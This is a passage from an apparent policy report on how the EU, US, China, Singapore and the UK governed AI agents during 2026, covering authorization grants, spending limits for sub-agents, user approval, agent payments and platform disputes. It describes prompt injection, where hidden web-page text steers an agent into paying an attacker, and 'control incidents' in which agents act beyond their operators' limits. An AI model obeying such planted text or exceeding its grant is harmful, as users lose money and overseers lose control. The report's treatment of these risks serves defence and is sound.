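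The Act's approach of sorting AI systems by use is defensible because it protects people when a wrong decision could lose them a job or a loan, whatever technology produced it. A separate legal category for agents would also need a definition, and the Commission notes that the boundary between agents and other AI is blurred and still moving. The Act's broad definition of an AI system avoids that problem and covers agents. However, the Act's duties do not become stricter as an agent's access grows, except where autonomy and tool use count towards classifying the underlying model as a systemic risk.

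The Commission calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. Other EU law still applies, including data protection law and, for compensation, the product liability rules.

### The United States relies on voluntary standards

Congress has not passed a general AI law comparable to the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the federal work on agents. NIST writes standards and guidance, but it cannot fine private companies for ignoring them.

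In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a request for information on the security of AI agents. The request, which creates no duties, asked companies and researchers about threats such as prompt injection and about ways to limit what agents can access.

CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists the initiative's subjects as security, identity and interoperability between different companies' agents and software. CAISI also planned listening sessions with the finance, healthcare and education sectors. According to Pillsbury's *NIST AI agent standards*, organisations had until 20 March to ask for a place, and CAISI intended to use what it heard in future standards work and possibly guidance.

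A different part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, works on how software can recognise an agent and check what it is allowed to do. NIST's *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026) announced a paper on this subject on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April. The centre asked how companies already use agents, which identity standards they apply, and how they audit an agent's actions. It said only that it was "interested in launching" a project to demonstrate solutions.

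By December 2026, the work on identity had produced the clearest, though modest, follow-up: a NIST blog series. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened the series in August with the case for a strong identity foundation for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued it in October. The posts may show where NIST is heading, but they carry less weight than even a voluntary standard.

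An executive order by President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal usage. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to comply. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and later federal documents refer to "SI agents" instead of "AI agents". The new name is not a claim about how capable the systems are.

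In October CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices, ranging from technical limits to notifying the government after an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also help those that deploy them. The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. An unauthorized payment can qualify, but an action that results from prompt injection does not, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. A company that used only this definition to decide what to report would therefore leave out prompt injection, one of the most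 common attacks on agents.

On 9 November, NIST also released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and of defences against them. NIST (2026) invites comments until 18 December and presents the draft as a common language for later standards and practice guides. The draft and the October practices are difficult to trace to any single programme from earlier in the year. The output so far consists of voluntary advice, a draft and blog posts, which is unsurprising because the work began less than a year ago and depends on consultation.

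Management changes at CAISI could affect the pace of its work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cybersecurity directors.

US state law applies to agents more directly. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Its drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover an AI agent that buys something online.

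Two newer California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 316 prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It applies to the developers of the models that power many agents, not to every business that uses an agent. These laws are only examples, and a company that operates nationally has to check the law of each state. If its agent harms customers, the company faces more risk from a state attorney general or a private lawsuit than from NIST.

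### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore published a document devoted to agents before China did. It announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA, the regulator that later published the OpenClaw case study, wrote the framework to extend its general AI guidance from 2020.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes the framework's four main parts. An organisation should first assess the risks and limit them, for example by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's access. It should make people meaningfully accountable for the agent, which includes deciding when a person must approve an action. It should also use technical controls and processes, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Finally,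 end users need enough information and training to use agents responsibly.

The framework addresses every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built or bought them. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. For example, if an agent leaks customers' details because its owner carelessly gave it access to them, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act applies, with penalties of up to S$1 million or, for larger companies, 10% of annual turnover in Singapore.

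Singapore's framework and China's Implementation Opinions have similar legal weight for a private company. IMDA wrote its framework for the managers who decide what an agent may do, so a business looking for practical instructions will find it more useful. The Chinese ministries wrote the Opinions largely for other officials, and that document gives a better indication of where regulators may later make rules.

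### British regulators apply existing law

The United Kingdom's regulators for personal data and consumer protection have each explained how existing law applies to agents, without creating new duties.

In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI with its "early thoughts" and four scenarios for how agents might develop over the next two to five years. The report is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. But organisations that use agents must still comply with the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026). Serious breaches can bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

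The ICO promised in *AI'll get that* (2026) to monitor agents throughout the year and to work with developers and deployers so that they know what the law requires. On 31 March it opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions, according to the specialist site Shadow AI Watch. That guidance is likely to matter for agents that approve or refuse applications without human involvement.

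The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026 for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for an agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

The CMA gives the example of a refund agent that sometimes fails to apply the shop's extended returns policy, so customers lose money they are owed. The business should have tested the agent against the law and its own contract terms, and someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. Once the business discovers the problem, it should quickly correct the agent's prompts or workflow. The CMA also advises telling customers that they are dealing with AI if that could affect their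 decisions.

RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not legally binding. However, the CMA can fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may require it to compensate customers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) adds that the authority's new direct enforcement powers cover the conduct of agents as well as people. Under these powers, the CMA can decide that a business has broken consumer law without first going to court.

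For a company whose agent gives customers false information about prices, this maximum is higher than the 3% that applies to most breaches of the EU's AI Act. British consumer law also doesn't need to define an agent, because it regulates how businesses treat their customers. But it applies only when a consumer is dealing with a business, so it doesn't cover a company's internal agent wiping the company's own records.

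### Joint advice from national security agencies

Cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 1 May 2026, a week before China's Implementation Opinions. The participants were CISA and the NSA from the United States, and one agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* gives the same list. Singapore and EU bodies did not take part.

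The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's autonomy later, TechInformed reports.

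This advice is close to what China's industry ministry told OpenClaw users in March, when it urged them to grant only the permissions a task needs. Security officials in rival states seem to agree on the basic precautions, even though their governments regulate AI very differently. The joint guidance carries no penalty, but a court or regulator judging whether a company took reasonable care may consider it.

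The table lists where the main instruments stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding force | Sanction | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law for providers and deployers | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices; up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Transparency duties since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
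| China's Implementation Opinions | Policy document; no fines or new powers | None of its own; older laws carry fines | Issued 8 May 2026 |
| US request for information, standards initiative and concept paper | Consultation and voluntary standards work | None | Began January and February 2026; no binding standard |
| US practices on agent incidents | Voluntary | None | Issued October 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | None of its own; data protection and other laws apply | Launched 22 January 2026 |
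| UK data protection report on agents | Early views on binding law | None of its own; data protection fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Published January 2026 |
| UK consumer guidance on agents | Non-binding explanation of binding law | None of its own; consumer law fines up to 10% of turnover | Published 9 March 2026 |
| Five-country cybersecurity guidance | Voluntary | None | Issued 1 May 2026 |

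## How authorization boundaries limit what an agent may do

To give an agent only the access its task needs, someone has to decide what it may do and turn that decision into limits that software can check. In China, the starting point is item 6 of the Implementation Opinions, which separates decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone. It also gives the user the right to know and the final say.

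### Which decisions the user keeps

The ministries did not say which decisions belong in which group. Item 6 sets no monetary thresholds and gives no test for sorting decisions, such as whether an action can be undone. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves open about product features, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans by itself.

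Other laws also reserve some decisions for people. Under Article 161 of China's Civil Code, people cannot act through a representative when the law, an agreement or the nature of the act requires them to act in person, as in registering a marriage. Officials can also reserve decisions in a particular field. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes Shanghai's trial rules for agents that help supervise government procurement. The rules treat the agent as an aid and leave formal findings to the body with the legal power to make them.

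Outside China, the company that designs an agent mostly decides what the agent may do. The type of action alone is a poor guide to setting these limits, because a deletion may be trivial or disastrous.

The user's final say also restricts what an agent should do alone. A user who later finds out that the agent moved a calendar entry can move it back, but can do little if the agent has sent money to a stranger. When an action can't be reversed, users have a final say only if they approve it, or fairly exact conditions for it, beforehand. The ministries did not spell this out, but it is hard to see what else the final say could mean.

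### Turning a request into a grant

A human assistant would understand a request to book a trip to Shanghai for under 2,000 yuan. Software needs the same request as a set of separate limits, which together make up a grant. 虎嗅网 writes out such a grant for a flight with a budget of 5,000 yuan. It allows payment, forbids signing contracts, expires on Friday and lets the user withdraw it at any time. A grant for the 2,000-yuan trip might look like this:

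| Part of the grant | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | One travel agent, acting for one user | The agent's credential |
| Scope | Search for and book trains and hotels | The type of tool call |
| Spending limit | 2,000 yuan in total | Earlier spending plus the new payment |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 | The time of the call |
| Delegation | One level of sub-agents | The number of steps back to the user |
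| Confirmation | Non-refundable bookings above 500 yuan | The booking terms and the user's answer |
| Revocation | At any time | Whether the user has withdrawn the grant |

These limits only work if a program enforces them. 虎嗅网 proposes a control layer between the agent and its tools. The model can only request an action. A separate program checks the request against the agent's authorization, then allows the action, refuses it, delays it, asks the user, or runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no lasting damage.

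Suppose the agent requests a payment of 640 yuan for a non-refundable hotel room. The program confirms that the call comes from the travel agent, that hotels are within the scope, that the grant is still valid, and that the payment would keep total spending within 2,000 yuan. Since the room is non-refundable and costs more than 500 yuan, the program also asks the user to approve the payment, and sends it only if the user agrees.

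The rules can be crude. 虎嗅网 suggests requiring a person to approve payments above 50,000 yuan, and holding any deletion of more than 100 files for five minutes while the system alerts an administrator. Such rules have the advantage that hidden text on a web page cannot change the result of comparing two numbers. Alibaba Cloud already sells a gateway that works similarly. It intercepts each call an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and checks who is acting, on which resource and in what context.

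Checking an agent only when a user installs it would miss most later changes. An agent that starts the day able only to read email may gain a skill for sending it that afternoon, and access to a payment service the following week.

Authorizations that expire protect users who forget to withdraw them. *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents have no direct access to passwords or keys, because of the risk of prompt injection, and that they obtain only temporary tokens through a trusted intermediary. Staff at Huawei and CESI, a Chinese standards institute, submitted the text to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, but the text is an individual draft with no official standing.

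Revocation can be slower than users expect. Many services verify a signed token without asking its issuer whether it is still valid, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. An attacker could keep using a stolen token for weeks after the user revoked it if tokens last a month, but for at most five minutes if they last five minutes.

### Where the user's grant, the credential and the owner's rules overlap

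The user's grant is only one of the limits on an agent. Its credential covers certain actions, and the owner of each system decides what agents may do there. An agent may take an action only if all three allow it. If G is the set of actions the user granted, C the set the credential covers and S the set the system's owner permits, then:

Allowed actions = G ∩ C ∩ S

Suppose the user in the example has authorized the agent to handle only the new trip, but the agent holds a token for the user's whole travel account. The travel site lets agents make and cancel bookings but not buy gift cards. The agent may book a hotel for the trip, because the user's grant, the token and the site's rules all allow it. It cannot buy a gift card, even if the user wants one. Cancelling a flight the user has booked for next month is the dangerous case, because the token and the site both allow it and only the user's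 grant excludes it. If that grant exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, no technical barrier prevents the cancellation.

An agent can exceed its authority without breaking into anything by taking actions that fall within C and S but outside G. OpenClaw inherits its user's privileges, so this set of actions is very large by default. The most reliable remedy is to narrow the credential until it covers little more than the grant.

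Companies face the same choice when they give agents to their staff. Ni and colleagues describe one design in which the agent inherits its owner's access rights and another in which it has a separate security context, and they leave the choice open. Inheritance is convenient and lets every system identify the person the agent works for. But an accountant's invoice agent could then open everything the accountant can, including files unrelated to invoices.

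The owner's side of the formula may involve several companies. 虎嗅网 points out that a user's authorization to book a flight does not oblige the airline, the bank or the phone's operating system to accept the agent. A platform may also refuse other companies' agents for commercial reasons but cite security as the reason.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent that delegates part of a task should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. The usual rule is that a sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's:

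Permissions(sub-agent) ⊆ Permissions(parent)

If the travel agent may book only trains and hotels, it cannot create a sub-agent that rents cars. The same rule applies at every further step, so authority can shrink or stay the same along the chain, but it cannot grow. Ni and colleagues discuss a way to apply this in which the main agent requests separate permissions for each subtask and each sub-agent receives a token that covers only its own subtask.

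The subset rule does not keep total spending within a budget, however. Suppose the travel agent, which has a limit of 2,000 yuan, delegates trains to one sub-agent and hotels to another, and caps each at 2,000 yuan. Both delegations satisfy the rule, because neither sub-agent may do anything that the parent could not. But together the two could spend 4,000 yuan, and ten sub-agents with the same cap could spend 20,000.

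This happens because the rule compares each sub-agent's permissions with its parent's separately, while the user's limit applies to the sum of all payments. The parent could split the budget in advance, with 1,200 yuan for trains and 800 for hotels. As long as the shares total no more than 2,000 yuan, this keeps spending within the limit without requiring the sub-agents to communicate. But a fixed split can block purchases that the user's limit allows. If the train costs 700 yuan and the only suitable room costs 900, the hotel sub-agent cannot book the room, although the whole trip would cost only 1,600.

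A shared counter avoids this waste. All sub-agents draw on one record of the remaining budget, and the control program accepts a new payment p only if:

money spent + money reserved + p ≤ 2,000 yuan

The reserved amount matters because sub-agents work at the same time. Without it, two sub-agents could both find the budget unspent and each pay 1,500 yuan. The program must therefore check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, before the payment starts. It then records the money as spent, or releases it if the payment fails. It must also detect repeated requests, since an agent that receives no confirmation may try to pay for the same room again.

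The counter that tracks total spending has to cover every payment, and none of the agents can be able to alter it. A payment company can keep the counter if all the money comes from one wallet. If one sub-agent pays by bank card and the other through Alipay, neither company sees the total, so the control program on the user's side has to add it up. Other cumulative limits work the same way, such as how many emails a group of agents may send or how many customer records it may read.

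### How a valid permission can still do harm

All these checks compare a tool call with the grant, so they are only as good as the grant. Users often give vague instructions. Someone who asks for "a reasonable hotel near the station" has not said whether a shared bathroom is acceptable, so no program can check a booking against that preference. Some products may use the language model itself to turn the user's sentence into a grant. Any error in that step sets the wrong limits, which the control program then enforces.

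Users also often grant permissions that are too broad, because they can't easily predict what a task will require and broad permissions spare them later interruptions. Some services make the problem worse by offering access to a whole mailbox or none of it, even when the agent needs only one invoice. The CAC official who explained the Implementation Opinions named elevated permissions as a source of risk.

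Prompt injection creates a harder problem, because an attacker can misuse a permission that the agent needs. A hotel's web page might contain hidden text telling the agent to pay a 1,900-yuan "deposit" into the attacker's account. The request would pass every check on the agent's identity, the type of purchase, the budget and the Friday deadline. A list of approved recipients would stop the payment, but a travel agent has to be able to pay hotels that its user has never heard of. The authorization boundary still limits the loss to 2,000 yuan instead of the whole bank balance.

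Some combinations of permissions are riskier than any one of them alone. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta advised that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads content from untrusted sources, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the user's data and send it away. Removing one property prevents this attack, but many useful agents, including one that answers email, need all three, and Meta recommended human supervision for those. In its February concept paper on agents' identity and authorization, NIST asked for views on how to prevent and limit prompt injection, so the agency considers prompt injection a matter of authorization as well as model training.

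### What users do when an agent asks for approval

User confirmation is meant to catch what automatic checks miss, but it works only if people read the requests. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the American AI company Anthropic, asks by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users accepted 93% of these requests.

Many users stop approving actions one by one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%.

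These figures fit what engineers call approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests begin to accept them automatically. 虎嗅网 warns that constant prompts will train people to click without thinking, though it offers no data. Anthropic's 93% acceptance rate alone does not show fatigue, because a careful user would also accept nearly all requests if nearly all were sensible. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who accepts 93% rejects 70, and the harmful one may or may not be among them. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests users rejected.

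However, Anthropic's study also found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Some of them had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise programming, because developers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can undo a bad change. It would be much less suitable for payments, because the money may be gone before the user interrupts. Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers, who probably understand the agent's requests better than most shopping-agent users do.

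Designers can make approval more useful by requiring it less often. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that running an agent in a sandbox reduced approval requests by 84% in its internal use, since actions that could not affect anything outside the sandbox no longer needed approval. A request to approve a payment also needs to show the user the recipient, the amount and whether a refund is possible. The control program should take these details from the tool call rather than from a summary written by the agent, because an agent manipulated by a prompt injection may describe a payment to a thief as a hotel deposit.

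### Human oversight in the EU and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest binding counterpart to the user's final say, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed it along with other duties. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

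Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an action before the system takes it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators wrote much of the article for systems that produce a recommendation or a score, which a person can disregard before it has any effect. An agent, however, may act on its own output within a second. If a recruitment agent rejects applicants and emails them immediately, a person can reverse the rejections only after the emails have gone out. A provider would probably have to hold the emails for review to make oversight effective, but the article leaves that to the provider's judgement and to future standards.

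Singapore's voluntary framework is more specific about when an agent should wait. IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests a checkpoint for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. Users may set further limits. IMDA also considers approval fatigue and recommends short, clear approval requests, training for approvers, and regular audits of whether the oversight works.

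The Singaporean advice is easier for companies building agents to apply because it is about individual actions. It also covers the travel agent in the example, which falls outside Article 14 because it is not high-risk. But a company cannot be fined for ignoring IMDA's checkpoints, as it eventually can be for breaching Article 14.

### China's convention on agent payments

China has turned the general language of item 6 into more detailed requirements for payments. On 24 August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a self-regulatory convention on agent payments, which took effect the same day. The association drafted it with its members under the guidance of the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes it as the country's first set of industry guidelines for agent payments. The convention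 has eight chapters and 34 articles, according to Caixin's Chinese edition.

The convention applies to members that offer agent payments. Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that the association's members include commercial banks, operators of clearing systems and all the major licensed payment companies. These companies had already started offering agent payments. According to People's Daily, Alipay announced in May that it had processed 300 million of them, and UnionPay and 15 banks introduced bank cards for agents in July. Some members had asked for guidance because they had no common standard to follow.

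Under the self-regulatory convention on agent payments, members must define the authorization boundary for these payments and sign an agreement with the user that sets out who is responsible for what. *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the duties that follow: members must strictly verify the user's identity and intention to pay, carry out payments only as the user authorized, and use measures such as transaction limits to stop agents from overspending or moving money without authority.

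Other provisions are more tentative. Members should "explore" creating a "know your agent" process, modelled on banks' customer checks, and sorting agents into high, medium and low risk. They should also explore keeping tamper-proof evidence of the user's authorization, the model's decision and the payment order.

Two consumer protections closely match item 6. Members must give users convenient ways to look up information about agent payments, which supports the right to know, and to switch the function off. The switch gives users a final say over future payments, but it does not recover money an agent has already sent.

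The association distinguishes three stages of agent payment. In the first, the agent helps the user make a payment. In the second, it pays by itself under conditions the user has set in advance, and in the third, it does so under much more general conditions. Yicai Global's English summary suggests that members must notify the association before launching any kind of agent payment. Yicai's Chinese report limits this duty to the second and third stages, and Xinhua likewise mentions only payments that agents initiate. Before such a launch, members must also test the service and prepare human support, risk monitoring and a fallback to ordinary payment.

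Alipay's AI Pay seems to belong to the first stage. According to BNE Intellinews' *China's Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents*, the user states a need, confirms the order and then authorizes the payment. In *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, Alipay+, which connects digital wallets, advertises agents that pay without the user manually confirming every small transaction. Such a service would fall into the second stage if a member offered it in China. Wang Pengbo, an analyst at Broadcom Consulting whom Yicai quotes, says that most applications still only assist with payments and that fully autonomous ones are not yet widespread.

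The second stage makes it harder to verify the user's intention. The convention defines an agent payment as one that follows both the user's authorization and the user's true intention, but a payment that an attacker triggers through prompt injection may be authorized without being what the user intended. The payment company can check both when the user confirms each order. If the user instead sets conditions on Monday and the agent pays on Thursday, the company can verify only that the payment meets those conditions.

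Chinese payment law already addresses a simpler version of this problem. For collection services, in which a company regularly takes money from a customer's account, the People's Bank of China requires an authorization that specifies the recipient, the purpose, the payment cycle or conditions, and the period of validity. A customer can meet this requirement for an electricity bill because they know the recipient in advance. In the trip example, the agent chooses the hotel, so the user can give the bank a budget and an expiry date but can't name the recipient.

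Transaction limits also leave the shared budget unprotected if each member applies them only to single payments. Two sub-agents could each stay within a 2,000-yuan limit and together spend 4,000 yuan. A member can prevent this within its own wallet by linking sub-agents to the same grant and adding up what they spend. Across several wallets, the companies would need a common format for grants and some way to share the running total. Four days after the convention, Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the financial sector to agree on unified standards for agents in payment systems.

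## When the user agrees and the platform does not

An AI travel agent that has its user's permission to book a room still has to use a website that belongs to someone else. The previous section described the website owner's rules as one of three limits on an agent, but did not cover how far the law lets an owner use those rules to shut out an agent the user has chosen. One strict answer, which Chinese lawyers call "dual authorization" (双重授权), is that the agent needs permission from both the user and the app.

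Other people's data complicates consent further. An agent that searches a group chat for the time of a dinner also reads the other members' messages. They have not agreed to this, and it is not clear that either the user or the messaging company can agree for them.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. Software usually operates another company's app through an interface that the app's owner provides and can close. Doubao instead operated apps through the screen, which does not require each app maker's cooperation. Experts quoted by 环球时报 compare this to a second person watching the display and operating the phone.

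Ordinary apps on a phone cannot control one another. Doubao could control other apps because ZTE had given ByteDance its system-level permissions, according to a Chongqing newspaper report of 12 December 2025. When a user asked for the best price on a product, the assistant opened one shopping app after another, compared the prices and ordered from the cheapest. It could also book flights and answer WeChat messages.

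Within days, people who asked ByteDance's AI mobile agent to run WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, saw a warning about an abnormal login environment and were logged out. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that two major banking apps, including Agricultural Bank of China's, also blocked the agent. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay showed prompts too, according to *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (Singapore Polytechnic, 2025).

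ByteDance replied that users granted the permissions themselves, that simulated taps began only on a user's command and could be interrupted, and that it did not store what was on the screen. According to DoNews, it nevertheless restricted the assistant on 5 December in finance, some games and the collection of points and rewards, and said it wanted to work out rules with app makers.

The consumer version followed on 14 September 2026 with a set of such rules, written by ByteDance. Under its Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a developer can allow the assistant, refuse it, or forbid only certain operations, such as screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026) reports that developers can also answer by email. During a 30-day notice period, Doubao would operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps, and others whose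 developers had expressly agreed.

ByteDance's own restriction, rather than a block by WeChat or Taobao, now stopped the assistant from ordering taxis and takeaways, which annoyed people who had bought the first phone. Several told the magazine China Entrepreneur that they were no longer used to ordering by hand.

The default reversed on 14 October, when ByteDance began opening the remaining apps to the assistant in stages, except those whose developers had refused. Developers can still refuse at any time. Those of apps belonging to Alibaba and Tencent had already done so, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝* (2026). A Doubao user can therefore authorize the assistant to use an app whose small developer never answered the email, but not some of the most widely used apps in China.

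### Two Chinese standards with opposite answers

The clearest Chinese text on dual authorization is *Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services*, which the China Software Industry Association issued in April 2025, before the phone came out. It requires an agent to get the third-party app's authorization first and to act only once the user has also agreed. Accessibility permissions let software read the screen and tap buttons for disabled users, and the document says operating systems should reserve these permissions for people who need such help.

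Six months later, in October, the same association issued *Security Requirements for Action of Artificial Intelligence Agent*, which says that third-party apps should *not* demand extra authorization, because that would interfere with the user's control. Three names appear on both lists of drafters. To compensate, the October text sets strict limits on the agent, which should not make payments, transfer money, close accounts or irreversibly delete data for the user. The agent may place an order, but has to show a reminder and let the user stop it.

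Both documents are group standards, which companies adopt voluntarily, so neither settles the law. ByteDance's protocol fits neither of them exactly:

| Rule | Must the app agree? | If the developer has not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Association standard, April 2025 | Yes, before the user does | The agent may not act |
| Association standard, October 2025 | No | The agent may act if the user agrees |
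| ByteDance's protocol, first 30 days | Yes | The agent may not act |
| ByteDance's protocol since 14 October 2026 | No, but it may refuse | The agent may act, as ByteDance opens access in stages |

The closest thing to an official position came in the industry ministry's notice of 6 November 2026 on phones with preinstalled agents. Xinhua reports that the ministry wants app developers to be encouraged to declare whether they accept calls from agents. This suggests the ministry leans towards giving apps a say, since the declarations would otherwise have little purpose. But encouraging a declaration is weaker than requiring dual authorization, and it leaves open how phone makers should treat developers who don't make one.

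### Amazon v. Perplexity

The American dispute is over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant a "user-agent string", a label in a browser's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

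Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA claim required Amazon to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this reasoning, the customer's consent could not replace Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

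On 4 August a panel of that court, the Ninth Circuit, vacated the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the panel's reasoning, which depends on how Comet works. The browser on the user's own computer loads the Amazon page. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press, and the browser carries it out. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that the CFAA concerns access by a person.

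They also noted that the CFAA is a criminal statute, so courts should resolve its ambiguities against liability. If Perplexity's access were a crime, customers who helped it gain access might be criminals too. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

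Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September. The injunction is gone, but the lawsuit continues because the panel had sent it back to the district court.

Chesney had asked whether Amazon agreed to the access, but the panel asked who was accessing Amazon. It concluded that the user was, so Perplexity needed no authorization under the CFAA and the panel did not need to weigh the user's permission against Amazon's refusal. The maker of an agent that runs in the cloud and logs in from the maker's own servers could well lose a similar case. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held that a company broke the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. WSGR Data Advisor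 therefore advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use.

The judges limited the decision to the CFAA's concept of access and expressly left open other claims, including torts. The ruling also does not require Amazon to allow Comet. Amazon can keep trying to block Comet by technical means, and may be able to enforce its terms of service against customers who use it.

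### How well the security arguments hold up

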